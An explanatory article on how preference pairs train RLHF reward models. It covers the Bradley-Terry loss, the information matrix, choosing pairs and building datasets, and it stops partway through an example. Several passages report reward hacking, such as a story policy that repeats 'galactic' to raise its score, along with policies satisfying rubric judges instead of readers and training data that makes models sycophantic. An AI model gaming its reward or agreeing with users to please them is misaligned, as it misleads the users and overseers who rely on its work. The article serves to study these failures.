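# Diverse and Hard-Negative Preference Data for Reward Models in RLHF

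## What does a reward model learn from preference pairs?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it where nobody can write down the correct answer in advance, such as when giving advice, explaining an idea or writing a story. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, gives the practical reason for the method, which is that judging is much easier than writing. Someone who could not produce a good answer can often still pick the better of two. Developers therefore collect people's choices between pairs of responses and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to give any response a numerical score. The language model then trains to produce responses that score well. At this stage, it learns what people want only through those scores, which are based on the pairs.

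### The three steps

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers first collect preference pairs by sampling two or more responses to each prompt and asking a person or another language model which is better. Each pair consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Annotators often grade how much better the chosen response is, but most developers keep only the direction of the preference. Meta used the grades for Llama 2 (2023), requiring a wider gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses when the preference was strong. The Llama 3 team dropped the idea after seeing diminishing improvements from it as they scaled up, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

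The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into a single number. Training normally makes one pass through the preference pairs, since further passes tend to overfit.

In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to new prompts. The reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty limits how far the policy drifts from its starting point.

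The recipe in this form goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which used about 10,000 examples to teach instruction-following, 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Current recipes have many more stages, and much of their reinforcement learning does not involve preferences.

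### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To fit scores to choices, the developer needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and assumes that a judge prefers A to B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). If the strength is written as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, the rule becomes

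P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It maps zero to one half, large positive numbers to values near one, and large negative numbers to values near zero.

For a preference pair, the difference that matters is the margin, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choice people actually made:

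loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected response 0.4 (invented scores). The margin is 0.8, so the model's probability for the recorded choice is σ(0.8), or about 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the margin would be −0.8, the probability about 0.31 and the loss about 1.17. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all pairs, which amounts to making the recorded choices as probable as possible.

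The rule makes the strong assumption that one number per response can account for everyone's choices. Lambert points out that the conditions economists need to justify such a number mostly fail here. Preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular when responses are complicated. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores reproduces all three choices. The model does best by scoring the three responses equally, which gives a loss of 0.69 on every pair. The Bradley-Terry model is a useful approximation, but some apparent errors in a reward model are disagreements that no score could represent.

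### What the loss leaves open

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both scores in the example above leaves the loss at 0.37. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the loss never compares responses to different prompts, and each prompt's scores can be shifted by a different constant without changing it. So a poem that scores 3 and a piece of medical advice that scores 1 may be equally good.

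Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does little harm in the policy step, because the usual algorithms also compare responses to the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for example, samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, which removes any constant the reward model added for that prompt.

The more serious gap is that a pair doesn't record why one response was preferred. Two responses usually differ in several ways at once. One is more accurate, but it is also longer, friendlier and broken up with headings. The model can lower its loss by giving higher scores to any property that correlates with being chosen. Suppose the chosen response is both correct and longer in every pair of a dataset. A reward model that checks facts and one that counts words can then reach exactly the same loss,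 so the data provides no basis for selecting the one that checks facts.

A reward model can learn to favor longer responses even when length predicts preference imperfectly. If people chose the longer response in 70 of 100 pairs, and length were the only difference the model could detect, the loss would be lowest when the model scored the longer response higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. Length would then be a spurious feature, one that correlates with preference in the data but does not make a response better. Lambert's list of what a single score has to compress includes helpfulness and honesty, but also tone, format, length, the annotator's culture and even the interface used to show the responses.

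If the chosen and rejected responses never differ in some property, that property adds nothing to the margin between their scores. For example, if every response in the dataset cites real sources, no pair teaches the reward model to lower the score of a response that cites an invented one. The model will still score such a response, but the score will depend on what the model learned before this training and from unrelated pairs. A dataset's coverage is the extent to which its pairs include the kinds of difference that the reward model will later have to judge. Training on a pair changes the model very little if the model already ranks the two responses correctly by a wide margin.

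### From scores to a policy

The policy step has an objective of its own. Write x for a prompt, y for a response, π for the policy and π_ref for a frozen copy of the model from which it started. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses, and the second is the penalty for drifting from the original model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence here is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the policy matches the original model and grows as the policy favours responses that the original model would rarely have produced. β sets the weight of the penalty relative to the score.

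This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in his textbook. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

With β = 0.5, suppose two responses were equally likely at the start. If the reward model scores one of them 2 points higher, the exponential makes it e^4, or about 55, times as likely as the other under the ideal policy. This happens whether the 2 points reflect better content or a mistake by the reward model. In practice, training stops well short of the exact solution but moves toward it.

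A policy under this pressure soon writes responses unlike those in the preference data. The pairs came from the starting model or from other models, and the policy changes with every update while the reward model, in the standard recipe, stays fixed. Training makes high-scoring responses more common, including those that the reward model overrates. An error that affected one response in a thousand in the original data can therefore become common. Accuracy on held-out pairs is a useful but indirect measure of a reward model because it reflects how well the model ranks the old responses. Lambert calls such accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". A larger β slows the drift but also reduces the improvement from training.

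Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward-model score without improving its responses, or while making them worse. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to write short stories, using a reward model fitted to human preferences between stories. By the end of training, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and its score had kept rising while an outside measure of the writing declined. An annotator comparing two stories would have had no reason to mark one down for containing the word, because the fault is its repetition across stories, which no single preference pair can show.

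### Where preference models stand in 2026

For mathematics and code, rewards that a program can check have replaced preference models. Baldo and colleagues say such checks are now standard, mainly because training against them can go on much longer before it goes wrong. In a typical case from NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the system compiles the policy's answer to a competitive-programming problem, runs it against tests, and awards 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. Lambert notes that many teams training reasoning models on checkable rewards have also removed the drift penalty, since the reward is less open to exploitation and the penalty restricts exploration.

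Open-ended tasks offer no such check, and developers score responses to them with both preference models and rubrics. A rubric is a written list of criteria, and a language model judges whether a response meets each one. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a paper on essay marking, gives the usual formula, in which the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. With three criteria weighted 3, 2 and 1, a response that meets the first and the last earns 4/6, or 0.67. A developer can read the criteria and see why a response scored as it did. Preference models apply to almost any task but can be opaque, according to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026).

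Rubrics have their own weaknesses. Baldo and colleagues argue that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, and that preference models remain valuable because they can pick up qualities that are hard to list. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, observe that rubric judges are often imprecise and that their criteria stay fixed during training, so a policy can learn to satisfy the judge instead of the reader. In their method, the judge compares the policy's responses in pairs, and the criteria change during training. Human readers preferred the resulting creative writing to the base model's in 70.5% of comparisons. This result supports the method as a whole but does not isolate the effect of the pairwise comparisons.

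Developers' reports show both approaches in use. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing conventional reward models, which output only a score, with a judge guided by rubrics. This approach still needs human annotations, but the report describes the set as minimal and diverse. NVIDIA kept more of the older method. During the main reinforcement learning stage of Nemotron 3.5, it sends each response either to a program that checks it or to a reward model, depending on the task. It then trains a separate chat model mainly by RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data, and passes that model's behaviour on to Nemotron 3.5 Super. It is hard to judge how common each approach is elsewhere because, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out, companies only partly document these practices.

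### Reward models that write before they score

The judge in DeepSeek-V4 and the reward model behind Nemotron's chat training are both generative reward models, which write out a judgement in text before giving a verdict. The reward model described so far reads a response and directly outputs a number. The generative reward model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) receives a conversation and two candidate responses, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks the two. Writing the extra text makes the model slower, so NVIDIA trained the Nemotron 3.5 version with a penalty on the length of its reasoning.

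The evidence is mixed on whether generative reward models judge better than Bradley-Terry models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies for the claim that they generalise better and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. Lambert still writes, in the September 2026 revision of his textbook, that they tend to trail existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Both claims can be true, because a benchmark measures accuracy on a fixed set of responses, while reward hacking depends on responses that a policy has yet to generate.

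Generative reward models learn from preference data too. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) trains one on curated preference pairs, with a loss much like the Bradley-Terry one above. The model compares each response with a fixed reference and outputs its confidence that the response would win. NVIDIA trained the generative reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano on its HelpSteer3 collection, votes from a public site where people compare chatbots, and synthetic pairs about safety. The model's reward during training depended on how closely its ranking and helpfulness scores matched the recorded ones, so it too could learn only from what the chosen and rejected responses contained.

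## What makes a set of preference pairs diverse?

Preference pairs can vary in their prompts, in their responses, in how the two responses differ, and in the people who choose between them. A dataset can vary widely in one of these and very little in another.

### Prompts, responses, differences and annotators

Prompts differ in task, language and length of conversation. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used a language model to sort the prompts of five open preference datasets by task. One, Code-Preference-Pairs, contains only programming prompts. The other four cover many tasks, but 37–51% of the prompts in each are requests for information, while editing, role-play, brainstorming and planning each account for 2–6%.

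Responses can come from one model, several models or people, and they vary in style and quality. Even when the responses vary widely, the two responses in each pair can differ in much the same way. If a developer writes prompts in forty languages and samples responses from ten models, but always pairs an answer from the strongest model with one from the weakest, almost every pair will contrast a long, accurate, fluent answer with a short, wrong, clumsy one. Thousands of such pairs can all give the reward model much the same information.

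*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reproduces a pair from PRISM, a collection of human choices between chatbot answers. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which is more accurate but also longer and more cautious. Other pairs differ mainly in tone. Lambert gives two replies that offer similar advice to someone panicking about a presentation, one blunt and one sympathetic.

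Annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. UltraFeedback, one of the datasets in Djuhera and colleagues' comparison, has varied prompts covering many tasks, but its quality scores come from a single model, GPT-4, so it effectively has one annotator.

### How much a pair adds

Coverage can be defined exactly if the reward is linear. Suppose the reward is r = w·f, where f is a list of a response's numerical features and w gives each feature a weight. If A and B are responses to the same prompt and d = f_A − f_B, their scores differ by w·d, and the Bradley-Terry probability that an annotator prefers A is p = σ(w·d).

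Let y be 1 if the annotator chooses A and 0 if the annotator chooses B. The log-likelihood of the choice is

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

Its first derivative with respect to w is (y − p)d, and its second derivative is −p(1 − p) d dᵀ. Here d dᵀ is a square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th entries of d. The second derivative measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the weights move away from their best values. A sharp peak fixes the weights closely, and a flat one leaves them loose. Adding up the second derivatives over all pairs and reversing the sign gives the information matrix:

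I = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ.

The result does not depend on the choice y, so a developer with a rough guess at w can calculate what a pair would contribute before paying anyone to label it.

A pair's contribution depends on how uncertain the outcome is and on how much the responses differ. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when either response is equally likely to win, but only about 0.01 when one wins 99% of the time. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares the second kind of pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability. Two near-copies of the same answer give p = 0.5, but they contribute almost nothing because their d is almost zero.

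With many pairs, the estimated weights scatter around the true ones with covariance I⁻¹, the inverse of the information matrix. For a new pair of responses with difference d*, the estimated score difference has variance

d*ᵀ I⁻¹ d*.

This is small if the training pairs often differed in the direction of d*, and large if they rarely did.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a version that holds for a finite number of pairs. Let k be the number of features, n the number of pairs, and Σ the average of d dᵀ over them. If Σ has an inverse, their result implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the new score difference is at most

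C · √((k + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)) · √(d*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ d*).

C is a constant, and γ shrinks as the range of possible rewards grows. Collecting more pairs of the same kind increases n but leaves Σ roughly unchanged. Only pairs that differ in new ways can improve coverage of a direction that Σ covers badly.

### Correctness and length

Take two features, correctness and length, with true weights of 1.2 and 0.3 (invented numbers). Suppose that in every pair one response is both more correct and longer, by one unit each. Then d = (1, 1) throughout, and p = σ(1.5), or about 0.82. A thousand such pairs give

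I = 149 × [[1, 1], [1, 1]].

This matrix has no inverse. The pairs determine only the sum of the weights, which is about 1.5, so weights of (1.5, 0), (0, 1.5) and (−1, 2.5) all predict the choices equally well. Another million such pairs would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not determine how to divide it between the two weights. If annotators always chose the longer, more correct response, the likelihood would keep rising as the sum grew, and the individual weights would still be undetermined.

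Each gradient step moves both weights by the same amount because d is always (1, 1). If the weights start at zero, they stay equal and end near (0.75, 0.75). The reward model then gives the same score to a short correct answer and a long wrong one, although the true weights score the correct answer 0.9 higher.

A few pairs that set a short correct answer against a long wrong one solve the problem. For these pairs, d = (1, −1), so the score difference is the correctness weight minus the length weight. The sum and difference of the two weights determine both weights. The table gives approximate standard errors for several mixtures, calculated from the information matrix.

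| Pairs with d = (1, 1) | Pairs with d = (1, −1) | Error on a new (1, 1) comparison | Error on a new (1, −1) comparison | Error in the correctness weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.08 | no limit | no limit |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.06 | no limit | no limit |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Twenty opposed pairs separate the correctness and length weights, which a thousand more pairs of the original kind could not do. Twenty pairs matched for length, with d = (1, 0), would also separate the weights, but they would leave an error of 0.53 in the correctness weight, about twice the error with twenty opposed pairs.

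A held-out test set drawn from the same source as the first two rows would not reveal the fault, because all its comparisons would also be (1, 1). Theoretical papers exclude this situation by assumption. For example, *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of the average d dᵀ is above some positive number. This means that for every direction, at least some pairs must differ along it. The smallest eigenvalue is zero for the thousand original pairs, and adding the twenty opposed pairs raises it to about 0.04.

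Poor coverage does more damage once a policy is optimized for high scores. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which the policy that always picks the top-scoring one falls at least 0.1 short of the best expected reward, however many pairs the reward model trains on. A cautious version lowers the scores of responses where the data leave them uncertain, and its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. This guarantee requires the data to cover the responses that a good policy would give, but not every possible response.

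### When annotators have different weights

The matrix above assumes that everyone shares the same w. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a common extension in which each annotator has a reliability β, and the probability of preferring A becomes σ(β w·d). A careless annotator has a β near zero and chooses almost at random. A developer can then choose both the pair and the annotator who labels it. But one β per person cannot represent someone who judges code well and poetry badly, or two people who want different things.

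More labels from the same people do not make up for having few people. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) bounds the gap between a model's average loss on its training sample and its loss over the whole population, when m people each label n pairs. For large m, the main term of the bound is

√(2 log(2/δ) · (V_within/n + V_between) / m).

V_within is the variation in loss among one person's comparisons, and V_between is the variation among people. Raising n, the number of labels per person, reduces only the within-person part. If V_within is 0.2, V_between is 0.02 and the budget is 1,000 labels, asking 100 people for ten labels each gives a main term less than half as large as asking ten people for 100 each.

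Even a large and varied group's choices may not be enough to determine its average preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) models a choice as evidence building up to a threshold. The probability of a choice depends on the strength of the preference multiplied by the threshold, so a mild preference with a high threshold can produce the same choices as a strong preference with a low one. If the threshold is unknown, no number of choices is enough to recover the average preferences, so the method also uses the time people take to decide.

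### Choosing pairs before labelling them

According to *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024), the usual procedure is to sample several responses to a prompt and pick two at random. Labelling responses costs much more than generating them, so a developer could instead generate many and choose the pairs that would add most to the information matrix. Statisticians call this optimal design, and they reduce the matrix to one number in several ways. D-optimality maximises its determinant, A-optimality minimises the sum of the variances of the weights, and G-optimality minimises the variance of predictions for new responses. In the correctness-and-length example, D-optimality splits the labels evenly between the two kinds of pair, while A-optimality gives about 54% to the (1, 1) pairs because each provides slightly less information.

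Shen, Sun and Ton tested eight selection rules on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. An existing reward model provided the labels instead of human annotators. Two versions of D-optimality gave the best and most stable results, both at ranking 500 responses per prompt and at picking a good one. Selecting only the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes did worse, as expected from the formula, because that rule ignores d. The experiment does not show how well the method works when human annotators disagree.

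The purpose of a reward model is to train a good policy, and some errors in its weights hardly affect what the policy writes. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) accounts for this in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The paper's criterion is the trace of F Σ⁻¹, where F measures how strongly each direction in parameter space affects the policy's output. Uncertainty therefore counts for more in directions where F is large. It proves upper and lower bounds on the policy's shortfall, both proportional to this trace divided by n, so the trace determines, up to constants, how good a choice of pairs can be.

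In their simulations, drawing pairs in proportion to how likely the starting policy was to write each response worked badly, and adding more labels barely helped. With real language models, they compared their design only with arbitrary selection. Using half of a pool of 160,800 pairs, the design led to responses that GPT-4.1 preferred more often. This result supports choosing pairs deliberately but doesn't show that this criterion beats a simpler one.

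### Measuring the diversity of a dataset

Nobody has a list of the true features, so developers measure diversity with substitutes. One is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Widely scattered prompt embeddings suggest varied subjects, but they don't show how the responses in each pair differ. To measure that, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compared the embeddings of the two responses. The responses in a pair were much more alike in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, than in UltraFeedback.

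They then trained reward models on only dissimilar pairs and compared them with models trained on random samples of the same size. Dissimilar pairs often helped a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with one billion or more. These models are old and small by current standards, but the result fits the theory. Similarity measures the length of d in the embedding space, not its direction, so a thousand pairs can all be dissimilar in the same way, as in the first row of the table. Conversely, two solutions to a problem that differ in one digit have nearly identical embeddings, even though one of them is wrong.

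Task labels such as those of Djuhera and colleagues make gaps easy to see, but they describe only the prompts. A dataset can contain equal numbers of coding, maths and writing prompts even if the better answer is the longer one in every pair. Djuhera and colleagues also scored both responses in each pair with an existing reward model and plotted the differences. A wide spread shows that some pairs are closer in score than others, but not why. In the linear example, feature differences of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) would produce a wide spread, but the two weights still couldn't be estimated separately.

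Another approach is to train a reward model on each dataset and compare the results. Shen, Sharma and Qin found that a model trained on 10,000 pairs from the safety dataset SafeRLHF could beat one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, so size is a poor guide to usefulness. But the datasets differ in prompts, responses and labels, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the gap.

The information matrix itself, computed from a model's internal features, comes closest to measuring coverage, but it depends on what those features capture. If they do not distinguish a real citation from an invented one, the matrix will not show that the data lack pairs that contrast the two.

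### Where the linear picture fails

A neural reward model has far more than two features. Liu, Shi and Sun list 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, so its information matrix can't be inverted with fewer than 4,096 pairs, and it may take many more if the differences between paired responses overlap. In practice, reward models can learn from fewer pairs because pretraining has already arranged the features usefully. In directions the pairs don't constrain, the learned reward depends on the model's initial weights and the details of training.

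The features also change during training. Zhu and colleagues treat them as fixed but note that InstructGPT continued to train them along with the weights. A set of pairs that covers the initial features well may cover the later ones badly, or training may create a feature that separates correctness from length where none existed. Han and colleagues handle this by replacing d with the gradient of the score difference with respect to all the model's parameters. The resulting matrix has the same form but is accurate only near the parameters at which the developer computes it. According to Liu, Shi and Sun, nobody has fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep networks.

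Shen, Sun and Ton apply the linear formula to the last layer of the reward model and recompute it after each round of labelling. They suggest that this works because the embeddings are already close to linear features. But their reward model was a small network on top of fixed embeddings, which makes the approximation easier than it would be if they were training the whole language model.

The linear model also applies the same weights to every prompt, so twenty opposed pairs about history would also set the weight on length for medical questions. A neural network can learn to reward length in one subject and penalise it in another, so pairs from one subject may not correct its behaviour elsewhere. Variety in prompts therefore matters more for a neural reward model than the two-feature example implies, and the informative differences have to appear across the range of prompts the policy will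 receive.

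## How are datasets built to cover more kinds of response?

The first public preference datasets were narrow in most of the ways described above. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's HH-RLHF, released in 2022, contains 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from 115 annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds that HH-RLHF's prompts were simple and its responses came from a few models that are weak by current standards. Developers have since broadened every stage of building a dataset, from choosing prompts to choosing annotators.

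### Prompts

HH-RLHF's annotators talked to a model and chose between two replies, so the prompts were limited to what they thought to ask. UltraFeedback and similar datasets from 2023 drew prompts from more sources, including ShareGPT (ChatGPT conversations volunteered by users) and existing question sets such as TruthfulQA.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, released in March 2025, takes its prompts from real conversations. Of its 40,476 samples, 46% are general requests, 22% involve code, 20% are in languages other than English, and 12% concern science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). The code and multilingual prompts come from ShareGPT, whose conversations end in April 2023. The rest come from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations ending in April 2024.

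Wang and colleagues grouped code and multilingual prompts by language and the other prompts by topic and complexity, then sampled from each group. The languages appear about as often as they do in ShareGPT, so Python accounts for 38% of the code samples and Bash for 1%, or about 90 samples. Chinese makes up 30% of the multilingual samples and Indonesian 2%. Sampling in proportion to use keeps a dataset realistic but leaves few examples of the rarer cases.

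Long conversations are harder to reuse. NVIDIA did not want ChatGPT's text in its data, even as context, so it replaced the earlier replies in each conversation with new ones from other models. It kept the user's next message, even though the user had written it in response to the original reply. Zhang and colleagues avoid this mismatch in their dataset, Community Alignment, where annotators write every prompt after the first.

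### Models and sampling settings

For each HelpSteer3 prompt, NVIDIA took one response from each of two models, chosen from a pool of 17. The models ranged from 2 billion to 340 billion parameters and included versions of Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi and IBM's Granite. All were popular in August 2024 and had licences that allow commercial use. None was made by OpenAI or Anthropic or released in the past two years. NVIDIA was still training reward models on this dataset in 2026, so those reward models may have been trained on few examples of the mistakes typical of newer systems.

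Developers can use a larger pool if people don't have to read every response. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generate responses with 30 models from 12 families. Following UltraFeedback, they also tell each model to focus on helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty, chosen at random, so the same model can give noticeably different answers to the same prompt.

Another way to vary responses is to change the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, while at one it samples according to its own probabilities. Higher temperatures produce different wording, but not necessarily different content. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 and found that raising the temperature did not consistently widen the range of values in the models'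 answers.

### Turning responses into pairs

When a prompt has more than two responses, the number of usable pairs depends on what the annotator records. PRISM's annotators rate every response from 1 to 100, so four responses with different ratings give six pairs. Community Alignment's annotators only pick the best of four. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that this leaves the ranking of the other three unknown. The only usable pairs are therefore the three that match the best response with each of the others.

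UltraFeedback samples four responses for each prompt, has a language model rate them, and pairs the best with a random one of the others. This keeps the chosen responses good and the rejected ones varied. Another approach avoids labelling by pairing a response from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and assuming that the large model's response is better.

Melikidze and colleagues compared these rules on UltraFeedback's prompts. They built a dataset with each rule and used it to train a Bradley-Terry reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of reward-model accuracy. They also trained a policy on the same pairs with DPO and averaged its scores on four benchmarks. The table shows gains over the untrained model, which scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2 and averaged 0.506 on the policy benchmarks.

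| How the pair is chosen | Responses to judge per prompt | Reward-model gain | Policy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 2 | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | 4 | 0.287 | 0.036 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.318 | 0.111 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 0.100 | 0.137 |
| Two that are both predicted to be good | 2 | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| Widest plausible gap in quality | 2 | 0.339 | 0.120 |

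Building every pair from the same two Qwen models produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues blame the lack of variety, which fits the earlier example of pairs that all differ in the same way. A DPO policy can improve by moving towards the large model's style, but a reward model has to judge responses from many other sources. Random pairs from the full pool, which take little thought to choose, improved the reward model nearly three times as much as the Qwen pairs did.

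The last rule in the table, DeltaUCB, uses a model that predicts each response's quality and how uncertain that prediction is. It picks the pair with the largest plausible quality gap, given that uncertainty. DeltaUCB does well even though the information formula gives little weight to pairs with a predictable winner. This may be because it also favours responses whose quality is uncertain, and because responses of very different quality probably differ in more features. A language model supplied all the labels, so the ranking of the rules might change with human annotators, who make different mistakes.

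Ai2, a non-profit research institute, relies heavily on the large-and-small method for DPO. Its *Olmo 3* (2025) uses the same two Qwen models and adds pairs that GPT-4.1 judged. Ai2 first tried to update the UltraFeedback recipe with a better judge and newer models, but the new data did not improve on its older dataset and sometimes made the model worse. For chat, Ai2 also dropped pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens, which limits how much a model can learn from length alone.

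More recent work shows some limits of using one fixed pair of models. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), training a one-billion-parameter Olmo model on response pairs built this way raised its average score on four benchmarks by only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. The two models also differ in more than quality. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that pairs on neutral subjects can make the trained model more inclined to agree with whatever the user believes, which a developer would miss by checking only the subjects of the prompts.

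When a task includes a rule that a program can check, developers can build preference pairs around that rule. Lambert gives the example of a poem in which every sentence must begin with "g". The developer generates one response from the full prompt and another from the prompt without the rule, then uses the first as the chosen response. These pairs differ in a specific way that ordinary sampling might rarely produce.

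### Labels and scales

UltraFeedback used GPT-4 instead of human annotators because GPT-4 was cheap and more reliable than poorly supervised crowdworkers. Wang and colleagues object that this limits the labels to GPT-4's accuracy, which was 86.0% on RewardBench, and that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. A newer judge can also be biased, and if it is the only judge, its biases affect every label.

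NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets have always used human annotators, and HelpSteer3 added specialists. Annotators needed a relevant degree for STEM samples, software engineering work experience for code, and fluency in the language for multilingual samples. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Three to five annotators judged each sample independently. They could look up facts online but not consult a language model.

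Each annotator chose one of six grades, from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so annotators had to choose the response they preferred, although they could mark both as invalid. NVIDIA kept the three grades closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. Grades of +1, +1 and −1 average to 0.33, which rounds to zero, so the released data has seven possible values. NVIDIA left the zeros out of reward-model training. It discarded a sample if the three closest grades were more than two points apart, or if any annotator had marked both responses as invalid.

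The remaining grades agree closely, with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.89 out of a maximum of 1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the filtering accounts for some of this agreement. NVIDIA treats large disagreements as a sign that a question is too subjective or that someone missed something. This is sensible for coding errors but less so for moral or political questions, where disagreement may accurately reflect divided opinion.

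Grades also differed between the two companies that supplied annotators. Annotators from the company that handled general, STEM and code samples often chose 2 in either direction, while grades from the company that handled multilingual samples cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give firmer answers, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and so the responses differed less.

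NVIDIA's instructions for code asked the specialist annotators to consider comments and style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on the code samples scored 54.8%, where chance is 50%, on the coding part of JudgeBench, which counts only whether the code is correct. The annotators may have followed the instructions exactly, but they were judging more than the benchmark tests.

Other datasets use different scales. HH-RLHF had eight grades, which its developers reduced to a simple preference for training. MultiPref, as described in *ResponseRank* (2025), has two expert and two crowdworker judgements for each of 10,461 pairs. It allows ties, which make up 26% of the judgements after the longest responses are removed. Without a tie option, annotators would have to pick a response in these cases, and their choices may be close to random.

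Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" can help identify these weak preferences. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was low for pairs they had first graded "slightly better", so the study tested its models only on the "much better" pairs. This makes the labels more dependable but removes many close comparisons.

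### On-policy and pooled responses

UltraFeedback, HelpSteer3 and PRISM all pool responses from many different models. On-policy data instead uses responses from the policy itself or a recent version of it, so it covers the mistakes the policy makes. For example, if the policy often ends its answers with an invented reference, on-policy pairs will include that mistake, which might be missing from pairs drawn from 30 other models.

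Responses pooled from several models cover mistakes that the policy doesn't make yet but could make after more training. They can also be reused across projects, while on-policy pairs become outdated as the policy changes. But the reward model can learn to recognise particular models in the pool. If one model wins most of its comparisons, the reward model can lower its loss by giving that model's style higher scores, even where the style has nothing to do with the quality of the answer.

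Lambert writes that research has found on-policy data particularly important for effective RLHF, compared with popular datasets that pool other models' responses. He also says that this is poorly documented in public, and much of his evidence comes from early Anthropic and Meta reports that describe several rounds of training. Melikidze and colleagues compare a wide pool with a narrow one but never test responses taken only from the model in training, so their results cannot show whether on-policy data works better.

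There is also a mathematical reason to care who wrote the responses. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a fitted reward model can depend on the policy that produced its data, even with unlimited comparisons. Suppose a policy gives three answers to a question:

- A is brief and correct.
- B is detailed and correct.
- C is detailed and contains a mistake.

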